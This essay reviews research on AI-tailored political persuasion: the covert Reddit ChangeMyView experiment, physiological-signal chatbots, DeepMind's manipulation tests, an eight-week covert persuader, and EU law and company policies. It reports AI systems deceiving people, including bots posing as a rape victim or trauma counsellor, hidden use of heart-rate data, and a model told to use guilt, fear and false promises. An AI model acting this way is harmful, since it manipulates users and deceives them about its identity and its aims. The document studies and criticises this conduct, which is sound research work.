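The extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI received only the post. For tailored ones, a language model first read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers trained GPT-4o to write in the forum's style, using comments that had won a delta. Software randomly assigned each post one of the three kinds and produced 16 drafts, and a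 language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted.

| Author of the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
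| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The gain from tailoring was therefore 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, the confidence interval for that gain runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring helped.

The AI's lead over people is much larger, but the comparison is uneven because the human figure includes hasty comments, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. A comparison with experts, users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, partly answers this objection. The generic AI did better than about 96% of them, and the tailored AI better than about 98%. Leaving out more than half of the posts could also have biased the results, if the replies influenced who deleted a post.

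Some of the AI's success may have come from inventing personal experience. According to the forum moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the AI's invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers reasonably treat first-hand testimony as evidence, so these comments misrepresented information whether or not they were tailored. The abstract doesn't compare comments with and without invented identities, so the identities' effect is unknown.

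The researchers argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. But the forum bans undisclosed AI, so posters had good reason to expect replies from people. They also hadn't agreed to let anyone search their history for clues about their ethnicity or politics. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the system prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

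The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators complained to the university. Among other things, they objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to tailored ones without consulting it again. A university spokesperson, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, said the commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though this advice was not legally binding.

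The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The moderators made the affair public in late April. Reddit then banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

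### Adapting to a heartbeat

The baker can't stop her pupils from widening, even if she chooses not to mention her rent. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen beforehand.

In two of the conversations, the model received these measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it, and never mention the signals. Participants first had one conversation with the signals and one without, knowing none of this. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot could read the signals, and they had another conversation of each kind.

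Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with signals and 26% of those without. The average difference in movement was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

That is a large effect for tailoring, but the study was very small and the chatbot's instructions changed along with its data. When it had the signals, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, and this style might persuade people regardless of how well the chatbot interprets their pupil data. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions the same and giving the chatbot another person's heart rate.

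Even if the signals made no difference, participants had no way to check how the chatbot was using them. One still couldn't tell after learning about the signals.

### Five days with a chatbot

People also reveal more about themselves as they get used to a chatbot. In Google DeepMind's five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues gave the chatbot a survey persona, memories of earlier chats or no personal information. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Tailoring made no detectable difference to these trends. Because everyone used a chatbot, some of the change could reflect growing familiarity with the task.

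After the first session, both tailored groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without tailoring, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may come across as presumptuous. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. All it had in common with the survey version was its instructions on how to tailor, so those instructions may have put people off. The survey group's willingness to follow advice later rose faster than that of the group without tailoring.

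After five days, people in the memory group and the group without tailoring had become less comfortable seeking advice from other people, while the survey group showed no such decline.

People whose chatbot had a memory may also have revealed more about themselves. Their messages contained an average of 3.34 personal disclosures per session, compared with 3.04 in the group without tailoring. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosures increased significantly faster in the memory group. These people didn't report sharing more than the others. If the result holds up, the baker could help build a detailed profile of herself without noticing.

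The study suggests that much of the trust a manipulator would need can develop through ordinary use, with or without a profile. It isn't evidence of manipulation, because none of these chatbots was trying to persuade people of a position.

### Testing an AI for manipulation

A separate Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measured manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group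 read cards that favoured one side.

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

Using manipulative tactics more often didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The version told to manipulate did better on some measures, such as strengthening people's existing views about investments and reversing their views about supplements. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

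Beliefs changed less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged outsiders or sowed doubt. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Every AI in the experiments also had a covert goal, so we can't tell from them how persuasive an openly partisan chatbot would have been.

The researchers didn't vary tailoring, and they leave highly tailored manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 models, but GPT-4o plays the human user and another version of GPT-4o is the judge. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but simulated users are a poor guide to whether real people would give in.

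### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out that this defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. A false promise of compensation would probably not be banned if it got the baker to sign a petition, but might be if it led her to take out a ruinous loan. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out personality traits, so the grandfather's age counts but his anxiety might not, unless it amounts to a disability.

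Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to use it for that purpose. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions, even if the person consents. Adverts must also carry a label and state who paid for them and whether they were targeted. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU when these rules came in.

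Applied to the four ways of arguing for the closure, the two laws leave large gaps:

| Form of tailoring | AI Act, Article 5 | Political advertising regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Openly, to reasons the reader has stated | Not banned | Adverts need explicit consent |
| From undisclosed data | Banned only if it also manipulates or exploits, with significant harm likely | Banned in online adverts |
| To a vulnerability | Banned for listed vulnerabilities if significant harm is likely | Banned in online adverts if it relies on health data |
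| With false claims | Banned if purposefully deceptive and significant harm is likely | Doesn't regulate whether claims are true |

The second law covers only political advertising, not commercial messages. If the baker asks an ordinary chatbot about the closure, the answer is probably not an advert, even if the chatbot draws on a stored memory of her political views.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. That rule would matter for bots like those on ChangeMyView, but it doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that its arguments are tailored to the reader. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to tell people what personal data they use and why, but a general privacy notice can meet that duty without showing the baker how her data shaped a particular reply.

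### What AI companies prohibit

Company policies are more specific about political tailoring. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban using its services for political campaigning. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows general political persuasion but not content designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group for political ends. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but continued to prohibit voter targeting and deceptive political uses.

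These policies would prohibit a campaign from profiling the baker and writing to her about her rent. They are much less clear about a chatbot that has a lot of information about a user and adapts its political answers to them, without anyone directing it to persuade. The companies enforce the rules themselves and can do little about models that run on other people's computers, such as the small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive with a reward model.

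### Does telling people weaken the effect?

The case for disclosure depends on people reading more critically once they know about the tailoring. In *Sensed but Not Told*, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell by about 1.6 points when participants learned about the signals, and the advantage of having the signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

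Other experiments also give little reason to expect a warning to help much. In Carrella and colleagues' study, pop-ups made no meaningful difference to the advantage of matched adverts, though that study too measured ratings. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant did worse when it announced its tailoring, but it also gave longer explanations. These studies could have missed a modest effect, and only a larger experiment that randomly assigns disclosure could settle the question.

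Secrecy does not guarantee that persuasion works. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found little change after two months of covert persuasion.

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make people harder to persuade, because it lets them refuse the tailoring. A single notice at the start is not enough for that. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends a constant indicator while a system is using such data, a log that outsiders can check, and a way to switch off the adaptation without losing the service. The baker could use that switch to get the generic argument for the closure, compare it with the one tailored to her, and see which reasons the chatbot had left out.

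## Do tailored arguments change minds outside experiments?

When researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, they make sure that those people see its arguments and pay attention to them. Outside a study, the baker has to come across the case for the Saturday closure, pay attention to it and find it convincing. She then has to stay convinced when the other shopkeepers tell her the opposite. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on AI and political persuasion leaves out whether people would come across an argument and pay attention to it, and measures only how much their views change once they do.

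An invented example shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose a town has 20,000 adults, and the council advertises a chatbot that argues for the closure. The chatbot is very persuasive, and a conversation with it raises support for the closure by 10 percentage points.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advert | 50% of adults | 10,000 |
| Talk to the chatbot | 2% of those | 200 |
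| Become supporters because of it | 10% of those | 20 |
| Still support the closure a month later | 40% of those | 8 |

Eight people are 0.04% of the town. If tailoring raised the chatbot's effect from 10 points to 11, the council would gain less than one extra lasting supporter. If twice as many people talked to the chatbot, it would gain eight more. Tailoring would therefore help the council more by getting people to start a conversation than by making the conversation more convincing.

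Rival messages can undo even a large change in belief, just as later corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs that GPT-4o had created. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants write mock social media posts after an AI had argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The posts improved greatly when the AI had argued against the theory but changed little when it had argued for it, so conspiracy beliefs created by AI may not spread far.

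### Who will talk to a chatbot about politics?

A widely repeated figure suggests that hardly anyone is willing to discuss politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, summarizes the figure as only 73 willing people out of 8,000.

The figure comes from a small trial by Chen and colleagues, who bought adverts on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people the adverts reached, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9% of those reached) wrote at least two. An earlier advert that offered no money cost about $200 and led to 55 conversations.

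Many of the other 8,000 or so people may have scrolled past without reading the offer, rather than refusing to talk. The 0.9% measures how well one advert worked. People who already use a chatbot every day might be much more willing to discuss politics with it.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that each vote gained would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. Simon cites this estimate as a sign that persuasion has become "dirt cheap", at least in theory. But the estimate depends heavily on one assumption.

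In their first survey experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points a month later. The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive if people saw it as an ordinary YouTube advert. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect. If they had used the median answer and changed nothing else, they would have estimated that the video adverts cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

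They also calculated that if the $1 offer reached 130 million American adults, it would gain about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the people reached.

Those experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither did better than the human-made videos. Newer models were more persuasive than campaign adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which had 19,145 participants. But a more persuasive model doesn't by itself lead more people to talk to it.

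### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla got around the problem of recruiting listeners by giving people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- the same kind of chatbot without this modification
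- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, as in the earlier calculations, the covert chatbot moved people by less than one point and the open conversation moved them by nine. Nine points is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger experiments, so these participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect may be due to chance, because if the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error was probably larger than the effect of 0.034 standard deviations.

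The covert chatbot may have had so little effect because its arguments were weak or because it rarely got to use them. Suppose only one person in ten brought up the policy, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest. An average of 0.034 would then mean an effect of 0.34 on the people who did bring it up, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. We can't tell from the average alone which explanation is right. But because users decide what they talk about, the average does show what someone using this method could expect over eight weeks.

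The experiment tests tailoring only indirectly. The chatbot chose its side according to each person's view, whereas tailoring changes the argument for a fixed position. Like any chatbot, it could presumably also respond to what people had just typed. No group received covert arguments that ignored the user, so the experiment can't show how much this adaptation contributed, but the total effect was so small that it can't have added much on average.

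Several other possibilities remain untested. The chatbot argued about a single economic policy and waited for users to raise it. One that steered conversations towards politics would get more chances to argue, but people might notice. A persuader could also work on many issues at once, or for years. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade than any effect the covert chatbot had in the first week.

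The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion is fair for covert persuasion of this kind, but it applies less clearly to people who ask a chatbot for its opinion.

### Tailored adverts in a real advertising system

An advert has to attract attention before it can persuade, so this is where tailoring might be expected to help most. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested this on Meta's platforms in a study presented at a 2026 conference. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model to write adverts for articles in The Guardian, tailored to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The models tailored each advert in one of three ways:

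- language: changing the tone or form of address, such as livelier wording for young people
- themes: adding ideas that the article didn't contain, such as nostalgia for older people
- emphasis: picking out parts of the article likely to appeal to the group

The researchers chose the best-scoring adverts for one travel article and ran them in the UK for three days, alongside a generic advert and an image with no text. Each one reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows the percentage who interacted with each version, for example by liking, sharing or commenting.

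| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Generic text | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Tailored language | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Tailored themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Tailored emphasis | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly increased engagement overall, and tailored language significantly reduced it among older people. But with roughly 600 people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more between two versions. It rules out a dramatic benefit from tailoring, but there could still be a smaller, useful one.

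Meta's advertising system makes the comparison harder to interpret. Its testing tool splits the audience into separate groups, one for each version of the advert. Within each group, however, an algorithm shows the advert to the people it predicts will respond, based partly on the advert's text, so the two versions can reach different kinds of people. If the tailored version went to keener readers, it would look more appealing than it was, and if the generic version did, the test could miss a real gain from tailoring.

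El Fraihi and colleagues measured this effect separately by running adverts with no instructions about whom to reach. When the advert was only an image, 63% of the people who saw it were men. Adding text tailored to women lowered this to 54%. Emphasising what young people might like raised the share of viewers aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%.

Tailoring lowered the share of older people in the audience, from 14% for the image alone to 8% when the text used language or themes meant for them. If the council wrote an advert about the old Saturday market for people like the grandfather, the algorithm might therefore show it to fewer of them.

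In every group, the cheapest tailored advert also cost one to three cents less per interaction than the generic one. So a campaign could save money by tailoring its adverts even if readers didn't find them any more appealing.

The researchers also asked 800 people from the same four groups which adverts they preferred. Men, women and young people most often chose the generic one, although it did no better in the live test. Older people most often thought their peers would like the version with tailored language, which had reduced engagement in their group. These mismatches are another reason not to rely on ratings. Likes and shares are also a poor substitute for evidence of changed minds. The adverts promoted a travel article, and nobody measured whether they changed an opinion.

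### What campaigns and influence operations have done

Plenty of evidence shows that campaigns use AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of them used chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections in November. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot because he wanted more voters to feel listened to. The chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. A campaign could use those records as reader profiles, but collecting them doesn't show that it has tailored anything.

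Much of the other documented use has little to do with tailored arguments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, but these could still be the same for everyone who saw them. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 recorded cases and found political content in 71. The most common kind, in 58 cases, misrepresented the actions or views of well-known politicians, usually with fake video or audio.

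Governments and others have also used AI to influence people covertly. Tadepalli describes operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT, and hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public.

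There is much less evidence that any of this changed minds. One campaign that Tadepalli cites found that 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those chatted for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that would be 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Only a comparison with a control group could show whether the conversations won any votes.

The influence operations seem to have reached few people. OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, rated the spread of five operations on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. However, these are the operations OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

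Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI adverts, so effective adverts might have helped them beat their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and would already reflect any effect of adverts shown before they were taken. The result makes a huge effect unlikely, but a polling error of four points could easily hide a gain of half a point.

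### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Simon thinks tailored arguments do change minds outside experiments. In Simon's view, persuading people is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode" because participants have volunteered their time, they treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and it can write them long, well-organised paragraphs. A canvasser at the door has much less time to get someone's attention.

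The part of this argument about attention is strong, supported by both the advert trial and the 1.7% reply rate. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) raise the related problem that studies which require participants to have the conversation usually ignore whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to approach them with AI. A voter who doesn't consider it legitimate may stop reading as soon as they learn that the sender is a machine.

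Tadepalli's suggestion that participants don't hold their beliefs very strongly is less convincing. In the contest between AI and expert human persuaders, 48% of the people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. Some of them may have cared little about the policy, but Costello and colleagues also changed the minds of people who believed in conspiracy theories and could explain why they believed them.

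One reply to the sceptics is that small effects can decide close contests. An election won by 50.3% to 49.7% would go the other way if one voter in a hundred switched from the winner to the loser. The covert chatbot's effect was equivalent to about one percentage point, but in the experiment it argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed people in both directions. Someone who wanted to help one side would use it only on the other side's supporters. If those supporters were half the electorate and the effect were the same, the overall shift would be about half a point. That would still reverse this result, but only if the effect is real, carries over from policy opinions to votes, and lasts until election day, and if the other side does nothing in return.

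The second reply is that chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out. The company that runs the chatbot doesn't have to buy adverts or send texts, and it may have months of conversations to build a profile from. David Rand, who worked on the Lin group's voter experiments, accepts in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage is "a high bar to clear", but he still expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

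The eight-week experiment is the best available test of this second reply, and its results are only partly reassuring. The chatbot had very little effect over two months when it had to wait for its topic to come up and hide its purpose. But in the same study, one direct conversation about the policy had a large effect. If the baker asks her usual chatbot how she should vote on the closure, she starts that conversation herself, and the chatbot may already know that she dreads losing her Saturday trade. Chatbots' influence on politics will therefore depend partly on how often people ask them such questions and on how the companies behind them have told them to answer.
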